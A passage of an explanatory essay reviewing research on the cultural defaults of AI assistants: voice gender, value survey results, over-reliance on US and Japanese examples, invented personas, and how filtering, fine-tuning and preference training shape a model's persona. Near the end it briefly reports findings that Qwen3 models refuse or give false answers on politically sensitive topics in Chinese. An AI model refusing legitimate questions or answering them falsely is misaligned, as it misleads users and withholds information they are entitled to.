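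Some results are more favourable to neutral voices. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) raised the pitch of a masculine voice, lowered that of a feminine one, and asked people to name the altered voices. Participants gave gender-ambiguous names to the altered masculine voice 66.7% of the time and to the altered feminine voice 62.5% of the time. However, the researchers had already picked these two voices as the most promising of four candidates. Someone who names a voice "Alex" may also still hear it as slightly masculine or feminine, which a five-point scale would detect.

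People sometimes don't assign a gender to an assistant even when its voice has one. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite a study in which 20% of participants called Amazon's Alexa neutral or something other than male or female, despite its female name and default voice, presumably because they were thinking of the machine rather than the sound. This suggests that making an assistant sound like a machine could be another way to make it neutral. *Exploring How Agent Voice Accents Shape Human-AI Collaboration in K-12 Group Learning* cites evidence that accent biases may weaken when a voice is clearly synthetic, though even a synthetic voice has to pronounce its vowels in some accent. About half of the responses in Michel and colleagues' interviews also favoured a robotic copy of the speaker's voice over a lifelike one, so that people could tell it wasn't human.

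A voice that doesn't signal a gender can still signal an age or a region. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) surveyed people who speak through a device. Non-binary respondents described having to choose between male and female voices or accept a child's voice as the closest thing to a gender-neutral one, even though it was the wrong age for an adult. One of the few usable collections of recordings for training voices outside the two usual genders comes from the Mid-Atlantic United States and, according to *Lived Experiences of Power and Agency* (2026), lacks speakers of other dialects. An assistant trained on it might still sound American to a listener in Lagos, even if it sounded neither male nor female.

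## Whose values and examples fill an answer when no culture is named?

Giving the wedding answer British spelling or an Indian accent would not change its values or examples, so those need separate tests. When a question names no culture, models mostly answer value surveys in a secular, individualist way, and in several tests their answers are close to how they portray an American. Their examples come mainly from countries where the question's language is spoken, and then surprisingly often from Japan.

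### Secular, individualist and hard to place

The usual method is to give a model an opinion survey and see which country's people answered most like it. In an early example, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) asked five GPT models to answer ten questions as "an average human being", or as a "typical person" or "world citizen", and compared the answers with surveys from 112 countries and territories. According to Asseri and Asseri's summary of such studies from 2023 and 2024, the models repeatedly answered like people in the United States or other Western countries, even though more people live in Asia.

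In July 2026 *The Economist* gave the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981, to 25 frontier models. The survey maps populations on two axes, one from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from a concern with survival and basic needs to self-expression and individualism. According to the investor Tunguz, most models landed in the secular, self-expressive corner, far from most countries' populations. The magazine gave in-laws as an example of a subject on which a model's values matter, as quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026).

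The United States usually comes out as rather religious for a rich country, so a default in that corner of the map may be closer to the values of a Swede, or of one particular kind of American, than to those of a typical American. The models were also far apart from one another. The two furthest towards self-expression, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash, were close together on the map, although Google made the first and the Chinese company Alibaba made the second.

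Researchers disagree about how much it matters that a model was developed in China. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) argues that American values persist in Chinese models. Kan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, report that Western models consistently favour values like autonomy, while Chinese models favour values like harmony. They could both be right. If the American public scored 0 on a scale of collectivism and the Chinese public scored 10, a Chinese model at 3 would be more collectivist than an American model at 1, but both would still answer much more like Americans.

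*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, November 2026) provides a little evidence for the difference. The study gave eight models 42 questions on topics such as human nature, knowledge and morality, with 119 possible positions in total. Only two models endorsed collectivism, and both were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B).

All eight models gave the same answer on about half of the positions. Those answers described people as equal and interdependent, the political order as unjust, harmony with nature as desirable, and the highest state of consciousness as one that transcends the ego. These views could reflect Buddhist teaching or Californian yoga culture. We can't tell which from the survey, because nobody has established how people in different countries answer it.

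Lopez-Sola and colleagues' other questionnaire does have human norms, from 5,171 adults. Its 18 items measure whether someone sees the world as good, safe, enticing and alive (having intentions of its own). As a group, the models scored below the human average on all four, although Claude Opus 5 came close to it on the first three. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on "good", "safe" and "alive", and the post-trained version scored significantly lower. So the models' default outlook differs from people's in ways not obviously tied to any nationality, and post-training seems to have made it gloomier, at least in this one Llama model.

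### JEV, between an American and a Saudi

The company TypeSafe released JEV in September 2026. A user gives it a question with a fixed set of answers, and it returns a probability for each. It never writes text, which makes survey answers unusually easy to measure. Companies can use it as a cheap way to make decisions in software, and researchers have used it to predict people's survey answers.

Asseri and Asseri gave JEV 24 items from the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire based on the work of Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on dimensions such as individualism and power distance (how readily people accept inequality of rank). One item asks how important it would be to have a job that family and friends respect. The researchers described the respondent as American or Saudi, sometimes adding a gender, an age group or both, which made 12 matched personas for each country. They also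 asked the questions with no persona, and they used both English and Arabic throughout.

On a scale where 0 is the average American persona and 1 is the average Saudi persona, JEV's default was at 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. Seven of the eight ways of wording the request placed it near the American end in both languages, and the eighth did so only in English.

JEV's default was still quite different from its American personas, but in ways that had almost nothing to do with how those personas differed from its Saudi ones. In English, the default lay 61 points off the line between the two groups, which were only 100 points apart. For scale, moving one step on the five-point question about having enough time for personal or home life changes the individualism score by 35 points.

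The default may still lie within the range of JEV's Americans. Asseri and Asseri measured its distance from the average of the 12, who varied a lot. Among the Saudi personas, the gaps between old and young on five of the six dimensions add up to a distance of about 124 points, and the American gaps were similar. If two age groups are 124 points apart, at least one must be 62 or more from the average, so some American personas are about as far from the average American as the default is.

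The personas also reflect only how JEV represents each country. When the persona changed from American to Saudi in English, the answers moved 87% as far in the expected direction as Hofstede's published scores do, but they departed from those scores on individual dimensions. JEV's Saudi answers were much less long-term in outlook than its American ones, while Hofstede scores Saudis slightly higher than Americans, and the gap in indulgence was nearly three times Hofstede's. So 0.08 means "near JEV's Americans and far from JEV's Saudis", which is a weaker claim than one about either country. JEV also isn't an assistant, so this test doesn't cover the advice an assistant would give, for example about weddings.

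### The model's American and the actual American

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated, from −2.5 to 2.5, how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, are in each of 10 situations. The researchers had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate each society's average ratings, then rate the same 150 scenarios with no society named. These default ratings could then be compared with both people's actual ratings and the models' estimates of them.

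When no society was named, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was second closest. The average distance was 0.11 to 0.20 points, and Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Britain were also close. Typicality doesn't explain this, since the United States ranked between 40th and 81st of the 90 societies for typicality in the models' estimates.

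But when the researchers compared the same default ratings with what people had actually said, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th. **The models' defaults resembled their own picture of America more than they resembled Americans.**

The models' estimates for other countries were also poor. On average, their estimates for a society were 0.68 to 0.93 points away from the survey, and they made the differences between societies less than half as large as they really were. All 90 sets of estimates are therefore rather close together, so being nearest to one of them means less than it seems to. The models did best on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write explicitly about cultural differences in those behaviors, and did badly on ordinary behaviors like talking.

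The human sample limits this comparison. About 70% of respondents were students and the average age was 28, so "actual Americans" here means mostly young, educated Americans. If the assistant's default answers resemble those of students, they would look closer to every country in this survey than they should, which makes the American result more striking, if anything.

### Why Japan?

Examples follow a different pattern from values. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) used a language model to help write 1,320 questions on 66 cultural subjects, translated them into 24 languages and put them to eight models. A typical question was "What values shape family life in region/place?", followed by an instruction to be brief and choose the place. Another model extracted the countries from each answer, with 98% accuracy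 on a sample of 264.

The table gives the number of references per 100 questions. The first column counts references to countries where the language of the question is official, such as Mexico or Spain for a question in Spanish. The other two columns omit these references, so the Japan column excludes questions in Japanese and the United States column excludes questions in English.

| Model | Countries of the question's language | Japan | United States |
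|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Magistral Small | 73 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 71 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | 8.5 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Command R | 43 | 3.0 | 6.5 |

The question's language has by far the largest effect. When references tied to that language are excluded, Japan leads in five models and the United States in two, with a tie in Gemini. "Obsessed" is too strong for about one reference in every 19 questions, and "all" is also inaccurate.

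The comparison is also a little unfair to the United States, because the models named foreign countries most freely in English, where the United States doesn't count as foreign. If both English and Japanese are left out, each country is compared across the same 22 languages, and Japan's lead shrinks to 10,368 references against 8,782.

When asked in English for a cultural example with no country specified, though, the models named Japan about 27 times per 100 questions, almost as often as all the countries where English is an official language combined (31).

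The ranking also changes with the topic of the question, apparently according to what each country is famous for. The United States overtook Japan in questions about geography and the economy. Japan dropped to third or fourth place in politics and history, while China stood out in politics and France in history. Greece was prominent in questions about beliefs.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared training stages, in English only. They scored how evenly each model spread its references across countries, from 0 (all to one country) to 1 (equal shares). After post-training, the score fell in 11 of 12 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 70B, it fell from 0.79 to 0.65, even though the number of countries mentioned rose from 117 to 174. The post-trained models thus named more countries but concentrated more of their references on a few, mainly Japan and the United States.

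The developers of the OLMo models publish the intermediate versions, so the researchers could narrow this down further. Most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, the step in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In OLMo-2-7B, the score dropped from 0.84 to 0.63 at that step and then barely moved. The researchers reworded the questions as sentences to complete so that the pretrained models could answer them. Continuing a sentence is a somewhat different task from giving a good example, and this difference may account for part of the change.

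### Answers that are true in only one country

The weak point of the Japanese study is that its prompts include an instruction to choose a place, which ordinary users don't add. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country but which don't mention one, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" It includes the correct answers for 49 places.

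In languages other than English, the models gave the answer that is correct for the United States in 50% of responses. They would have given it in 26% if they had followed the countries where each language is spoken, because some of those countries share the American answer. Indonesia's legal drinking age, for example, is also 21. The gap between the actual and expected rates ranged from roughly zero for Falcon 3, from the United Arab Emirates, to 42 percentage points for xAI's Grok 4.

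Most of these cases are fairly mild. In the largest group, 17.5% of responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. A Korean who asked for the international phone code got Korea's, then the code for the United States and Canada, then Japan's. In another 8.7%, the model gave the American answer where it was correct for some speakers of the language but not others. In only 6.5% did the model replace the local answer altogether. For example, when asked in French about the signing of "the constitution", it gave the date for the American one.

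The measure also counts a response as American if the American answer appears anywhere in it, so a model that names five countries each time will score high even if it favours none of them. Post-trained models gave more answers per question than their pretrained versions, and the American excess had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of answers. Mor-Lan and colleagues reply that the extra country is very often the United States. Counting how often Germany or Brazil appears in the same lists would help show how much of the excess is favouritism.

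The American excess was largest for questions about language and about government and infrastructure, at 23 to 30 points, and only 7 points for leisure and culture. This fits the Japanese study quite well. Models seem to default to the United States more for facts about a state than for cultural examples. For leisure and culture, they favoured the most populous countries that share the question's language, which puts users in Honduras or Mali at a disadvantage.

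### Who is an ordinary person?

Another way to find a default is to have a model invent a person and fill in the details. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models the answers to a 24-item personality questionnaire and asked them to imagine the respondent. The questionnaire includes items such as whether you tend to keep in the background on social occasions, but none about nationality, race or religion. Each model invented 826 people in each of ten runs, and the table shows the average percentages.

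| Model | Female | Male | Non-binary | White | Agnostic | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 89 | 91 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 45 | 29 | 99 | 85 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 9 | 3 | 62 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 23 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 78 | 0 | 99 | 37 | 61 |

The invented people were on average 28 to 32 years old and lived mostly in big American cities such as Chicago, New York and San Francisco, with London the only exception. They tended to have graduate jobs in fields like technology, finance and design. None of them was Muslim or Jewish.

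The models agree much less on gender and religion. GPT-3.5's ordinary person is an agnostic woman and Llama 3.2 3B's is a Christian man, so language models have no single default person on these points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made 35% of its people Asian. All five models are old, and newer ones may give different results.

The questionnaire was in English, which could account for some of the American addresses. A test in Hindi or Portuguese would show whether the models then gave everyone addresses in Delhi or São Paulo, as the Japanese study suggests they would. The profiles came from questionnaires that GPT-4o, not real people, had filled in while simulating a group of students, most of them women of about 19. The models did not infer these traits from the answers.

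In a second part of the experiment, the researchers changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Claude, the share of white people also fell from 62% to 6%. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links the trait to being non-binary or LGBTQ+. These two models seem to have used an unmarked identity for ordinary personalities and switched to a marked one when the personality was strange. The Llama models did not make this switch, and their people remained white and overwhelmingly male.

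An invented character's culture isn't necessarily the speaker's, however, since a novelist from Lagos could set a story in Chicago. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) instead studied whose judgments a model shares. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 1,500 texts for offensiveness and 3,717 for politeness on five-point scales, then compared the ratings with those of human annotators whose race, age, gender, job and education they knew.

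Both models' ratings were further from Black annotators' ratings than from white annotators', by 0.19 to 0.22 points for offensiveness and 0.14 to 0.15 for politeness. For offensiveness, the distance also grew by 0.01 points with each year of an annotator's age, or 0.4 points between ages 25 and 65. Gender and occupation made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that the models don't represent everyone equally well but have no single default persona. This seems right, because the annotators' backgrounds explained very little of the distance.

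Even the racial gap may not show a white standpoint. About three quarters of the offensiveness ratings came from white annotators, so a rater who always gave the average rating would probably also be closer to white annotators' ratings. The researchers also gave the models different identities to see which changed their ratings least. But irrelevant details, such as a star sign or a house number, changed the ratings by similar amounts and sometimes by more.

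### Citing a culture and speaking from it

The label "Western" describes some of these results well, such as the invented people in Chicago and the secular answers to the World Values Survey. It doesn't describe the references to Japan well, and the language of a question can change the result completely.

The prompt's language seems to change examples much more than values. JEV's default was almost the same in English and Arabic, while the countries in the Japanese study changed with every translation. Eriksson and colleagues found an effect in between. Prompting in the local language made the models' estimates for different societies vary more, though not consistently in the right way. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either language. *Multilingual != Multicultural*, which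 covered Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, found no consistent relationship between a model's skill in a language and how well it matched the speakers' values.

These studies used different models and questions, so the contrast might not hold for any one assistant. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that even generic requests for advice get culturally different answers in different languages. If the contrast does hold, someone who asks in Arabic how to plan a wedding may get an answer that includes a henna night but still leaves every decision to the couple.

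Mentioning a culture is also different from writing from its point of view. A writer from anywhere could say "In Japan, people take off their shoes at the door," but a writer who says "Leave your shoes at the door" is taking the custom for granted. A count of country names detects only the first sentence. It can also mislead, because people tend to name a culture when they think of it as different from the reader's. Someone writing an American wedding guide, for example, has no reason to say that bridesmaids are an American custom.

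The many references to Japan could mean that models write from a Japanese standpoint, or that they write as foreigners interested in Japan. The second is more plausible, especially in English, but the study can't settle it because it told models to choose a place, and a Japanese writer given that instruction would also name Japan. One could find out by counting the cultural references that models explain. An answer that describes *onsen* as "hot-spring baths" is for readers who don't know Japan, and if the same model mentions Thanksgiving without explaining it, its ordinary reader is someone who already knows the holiday.

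The clearest example in these studies of a model answering from a particular place is an exchange that names no country. Asked in Spanish for the national emergency number, one model answered "911". That is correct in Mexico and the United States, but the number in Spain is 112, and a Spaniard could not tell from the reply that it was meant for somewhere else.

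## How does training produce the default voice?

Any stage of training could give a default voice its cultural standpoint. The evidence is strongest for the example answers that turn a text predictor into an assistant, because researchers have compared models before and after training on them. Researchers have mostly inferred how filters, raters and company instructions affect the standpoint.

### Collecting and filtering text

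C4 is a widely used public collection of web pages. Its creators removed every page that contained a word from a blocklist. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), this filter removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A program trained on tweets and US census data assigned these dialect labels, so they describe a page's English, not its author.

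The blocklist isn't the main reason C4 has so little African American English, though. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, found that 0.11% of pages were in African American English without the blocklist and 0.07% with it. Of the 12 collections they examined, one general-purpose collection had a share of only 0.007%. They also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than White mainstream English.

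These shares are uncertain, because three native speakers found no features of African American English in more than half of the C4 pages they checked. Many of those pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Of the C4 pages that did have such features, they thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts, such as one with the line "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the C4 pages labelled African American English overlapped with hip-hop lyrics.

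A model trained on this material could easily learn a caricature, which may partly explain the exaggerated imitations that speakers complained about in GPT-4. But scarcity doesn't fully explain the default. African American English makes up only about 0.02% of the main text collection for the OLMo 2 models, yet OLMo-2-7B used many of the dialect's features when asked to and almost none otherwise. Later training, or the wording of ordinary requests, must also affect which variety the model uses.

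It's harder to trace values to the training text. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that extra training on Arabic did not bring AceGPT-7B's survey answers closer to those of Arabs. Three Qwen2.5 models, trained heavily on Chinese text, also gave strongly self-expressive answers. The paper attributes these results to the survey, which consists of ten questions in English. That seems fair, since a model might express different values in Arabic.

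*Made-in China, Thinking in America* suggests another way American values could reach Chinese models. All 20 models in the study answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and Chinese developers may have trained some of theirs on the output of American models, as OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing. Even if they did, that wouldn't explain how the American models got their values.

### Example answers

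In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with supervised fine-tuning on two public datasets of example answers. As training went on, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o label the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

WildChat is a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. Training the smallest Llama model on it raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of the training. When Bhatia and colleagues trained the same model on Alpaca, a dataset of machine-generated tasks, neutral answers barely changed and supportive ones rose by 15 points. They think WildChat made models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, an older chatbot that often avoided taking sides.

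Supervised fine-tuning also did the most to concentrate the OLMo models' cultural references on a few countries. The preference for American spelling grew during post-training too, but the study that found this didn't separate the steps.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, both now old models, from before and after post-training, using 245 opinion questions that people in seven countries had answered. Before post-training, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' on a 100-point scale. The chat version's answers were 3.5 points closer to Americans'. The models also moved towards American opinion relative to Jordanian and Chinese opinion, but not relative to German or Australian opinion, so they shifted towards a group of countries rather than the United States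 in particular. Llama 2's initial closeness to Nigerian opinion may mean little, because a weak model that spreads its answers across the options will resemble any population with divided opinions.

In the same study, models read transcripts of a word-guessing game and had to supply the missing word. The base models got about 5% or 8% right, whether the players were American, Indian or Nigerian. After fine-tuning, one version of Mistral gained 36 points on the American games, 28 on the Nigerian ones and 20 on the Indian ones. This suggests that fine-tuning helped the model understand Americans most. But the test doesn't measure how the model writes, and the base models did so badly that a gap could hardly have appeared before fine-tuning.

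In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) followed Llama 3.1 70B through Tulu 3, a public post-training recipe. The model received descriptions of real people from 12 countries and predicted their answers to six World Values Survey questions. Ziaei then divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions vary as much as the real answers.

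| Stage | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After the final stage | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Fine-tuning therefore made the model underestimate how much people within a country differ, especially outside the West. Accuracy rose only from 50.3% to 51.2%, still below the 52.6% that always choosing the most common answer to each question would have scored. Qwen 3.5 9B did not show this pattern, as the gap between the two groups was at most 0.08. Because the model was role-playing assigned people, the result shows which societies it portrays crudely, not the cultural standpoint of its default voice.

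Post-training doesn't push every model in the same cultural direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) studied whether models put cultural norms or personal preferences first. Post-training moved Llama, and to a slight extent Qwen, towards allowing personal preferences, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards following cultural norms.

### Ratings

Preference training, the next step, depends on ratings of the model's answers. Ryan and colleagues note that the raters for InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, and that most datasets of human preferences since then haven't reported their raters' backgrounds. Three of the four chat models they studied learned from GPT-4's ratings instead of people's.

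Ryan and colleagues also examined a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. They gave it 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and filled in different countries as the answer. Its ranking of countries correlated at 0.93 with Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll. But the chat model trained with these scores didn't adopt the ranking, and its answers about countries stayed close to its base model's. Probably few training questions asked for opinions of countries, so the scores had little chance to affect those answers.

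When ratings do bear on a question, they can turn a small preference into a strong default. In the standard mathematical description of this training, the ideal result is

new odds = old odds × e^(β × g)

where g is how much more reward one kind of answer gets than another, and β is larger when training lets the model move further from its starting point. Suppose a model opens its wedding advice with "Congratulations!" half the time, so the odds are 1 to 1, and raters' mild liking for this is worth 0.2 points of reward. With β = 10, the new odds are e² = 7.4 to 1, and 88% of answers begin that way. With β = 20, they are e⁴ = 55 to 1, or 98%. The raters needn't be unanimous or care very much.

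Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training rarely changes the values set by fine-tuning, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets mostly take the same stance. "Rarely" seems a little strong, since one method raised the share of supportive answers about climate change by 27 points. When the researchers built pairs of answers that clearly differed in stance, preference training could change a model's values.

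The most direct test of cause and effect is an experiment in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026). The researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions to train copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including ones about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of the training. The models also increasingly took that side when answering in their own words.

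With more training, the models became worse at arguing for the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer fitted it. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of this ability and left the default largely unchanged. So a developer could, in principle, keep one default and still let users switch to another. The experiment shows that one-sided training can create a cultural default, but it doesn't show how any particular assistant acquired its own, because real assistants learn from many kinds of data at once.

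### Written characters and system prompts

Some developers also write down the character they want. Anthropic does this for its assistant, Claude, in a document called a constitution. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new archetype of an AI assistant, which post-training then draws out.

A model can learn a behaviour from descriptions of it, without seeing examples. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model replied in German, although that training included no German replies. In another experiment, adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the first stage of training made the resulting assistant behave better.

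Neither experiment measured cultural standpoint. A written description could affect it through manners, since Anthropic's *The persona selection model* states that the company trains Claude to be conversational and warm, and people disagree about how warm a stranger should be. But the description doesn't guarantee the result. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* calls shaping a model's character "more of an art than a science".

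A system prompt is text that a company puts before the user's first message, usually hidden from the user. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that system prompts can strengthen or weaken some of the same internal traits that training does, such as a tendency to flatter. So a company can change the voice without retraining the model. Measuring how much a particular product's prompt affects its standpoint would require comparing answers with and without the prompt, which none of these experiments did.

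### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the assistant's character inside three open models. While a model writes, its internal state is a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and answer 240 questions under five different prompts for each role. An automatic judge removed answers that didn't fit the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one point for each role, and used answers to the same questions with no assigned character to get a point for the default assistant.

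The Assistant Axis is the default's point minus the average of the role points. In an invented two-dimensional example, the default is at (6, 2), a poet at (1, 5) and a pirate at (3, 1). The average of the two roles is (2, 3), so the axis is (4, −1). A state further in that direction is more like the default assistant and less like a character.

The researchers also found the direction along which the roles differed most. It was similar to the Assistant Axis in all three models, with roles such as bard and ghost at one end and consultant and reviewer at the other. The table shows the roles and traits whose points were most and least like the default's.

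| Model | Most similar roles | Least similar roles | Most similar traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | Fool, zealot, poet, hoarder, narcissist | Calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious |
| Qwen 3 32B | Interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | Poet, leviathan, pirate, comedian, eldritch | Pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous |
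| Llama 3.3 70B | Generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer | Procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist, zealot | Strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive |

The roles similar to the assistant mostly involve organising, explaining or checking things for others, which fits the common impression that assistants write like educated office workers. But the comparison covers roles such as teacher and pirate without separating a Nigerian teacher from an American one, so we can't use it to link the assistant to a particular country.

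Lu and colleagues then tested whether this character existed before post-training. They added the axis to the activations of two base models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions mentioned supportive and professional roles, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious purposes less often. This suggests that the assistant is built partly from helpful human types that the model had already learned. The result also fits the secular answers that models give to value surveys, but only loosely, because people in these roles can be religious.

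Pushing a post-trained model away from the assistant end of the axis sometimes made it invent a biography. When asked to play an economist and say where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After the push, it said it was born in São Paulo. The default voice thus omits a birthplace that the model can readily invent, but this doesn't remove cultural assumptions, such as who pays for a wedding.

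None of the three models was among the most advanced, and none was using a reasoning mode, so current products may differ.

### Where the character might come from

Marks and colleagues call their explanation the persona selection model, and they credit earlier writers with the general idea. According to this hypothesis, a model learns in the first stage of training to simulate the people and characters in its training text, including fictional AIs. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

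On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of person is speaking. Marks and colleagues mention a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds, which then also began to state that the United States had 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. In another example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie". Probably no one trained Claude to say that it wears clothes. The model seems to have filled in the details of a human seller, who sounds like a rather conventional businessman.

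Researchers could test whether the hypothesis applies to culture by fine-tuning one copy of a model on chemistry answers in American spelling and another on the same answers in British spelling, then asking both about weddings. If spelling is evidence about the speaker, the first copy should make more American assumptions. If the copies differ only in spelling, the hypothesis explains less about standpoint than it seems to. Dierking and colleagues' result doesn't settle this, because their models may have learned individualism directly, without inferring an individualist speaker.

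Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They point out that current methods may be better at finding concepts a model learned in the first stage than new ones from post-training, which would make the evidence for their account look stronger than it is. They also say the Assistant isn't purely human, because internal features associated with chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa are often active while an assistant answers.

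### The axis in 31 languages

Lu and colleagues worked in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (November 2026), Yoo, Rozen and Harris extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. They used 30 roles and 50 questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol translated.

They compared the axes by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the invented axis (4, −1) and another axis, (4, 3), have a similarity of (16 − 3)/(4.12 × 5) = 0.63.

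Similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two independent English runs had a similarity of 0.969 to each other, and two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. The Swahili measurement is therefore noisier, but not nearly enough to explain its low similarity to English. If the true axes were identical and the noise was independent, the measured similarity would be about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93.

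The more web text a language has, the closer its axis tends to be to the English one. Similarity to the English axis had a correlation of 0.774 with a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Similarity averaged 0.846 for languages with more than 1% of the pages and 0.577 for those with less than 0.1%. The correlation also appeared in Gemma 2 27B (0.834) and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B (0.482).

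Chinese is the exception, with a similarity to English of only 0.621 despite having one of the largest shares of web text. Its axis had an average similarity of 0.509 to those of the other languages, which averaged 0.785 with one another. Yoo and colleagues suggest that Qwen's Chinese assistant may be defined partly by following rules, since other researchers have found that Qwen3 models refuse or give false answers on politically sensitive topics in Chinese. Yoo's team could not check this because they had no access to the training data. It would be useful to test whether Chinese stands out as much in Gemma and Llama, which American companies trained.

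**Differences in the axis between languages aren't yet evidence of cultural differences.** An axis is the difference between the assistant's average and the role-playing average, so a change in either can change it. Qwen fully played its role in 38% of answers in the languages with the least web text, compared with 82% in those with the most. It may be less convincing as a shaman or soldier in Swahili, and no human checked the translations. Weaker command of a language would also explain the correlation with web text, even if the values were the same.

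The assistants also have a lot in common. Yoo and colleagues found that the English word most closely associated with the axis was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages. But the axes could be similar even if the assistants differ culturally. The direction from a genie to a consultant might be the same whether the consultant assumes that the couple pays for the wedding or that the parents do.

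To test whether the geometry is related to culture, researchers could have the model answer the same everyday questions in all 31 languages and ask native speakers to identify the assumptions in each answer. They would then check whether the answers are less American in languages whose axes are less similar, after controlling for fluency. They could also add the difference between the Swahili and English axes to the model's activations while it writes in English, and see whether its wedding advice changes.

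## Does the default voice change how its users write and speak?

When people write with suggestions from an AI system, their writing becomes more like the system's. Some of the words it uses often have also become more common in unscripted speech, although the most famous one, "delve", has since become less common. It is not yet known whether a synthetic voice can change someone's everyday accent.

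### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

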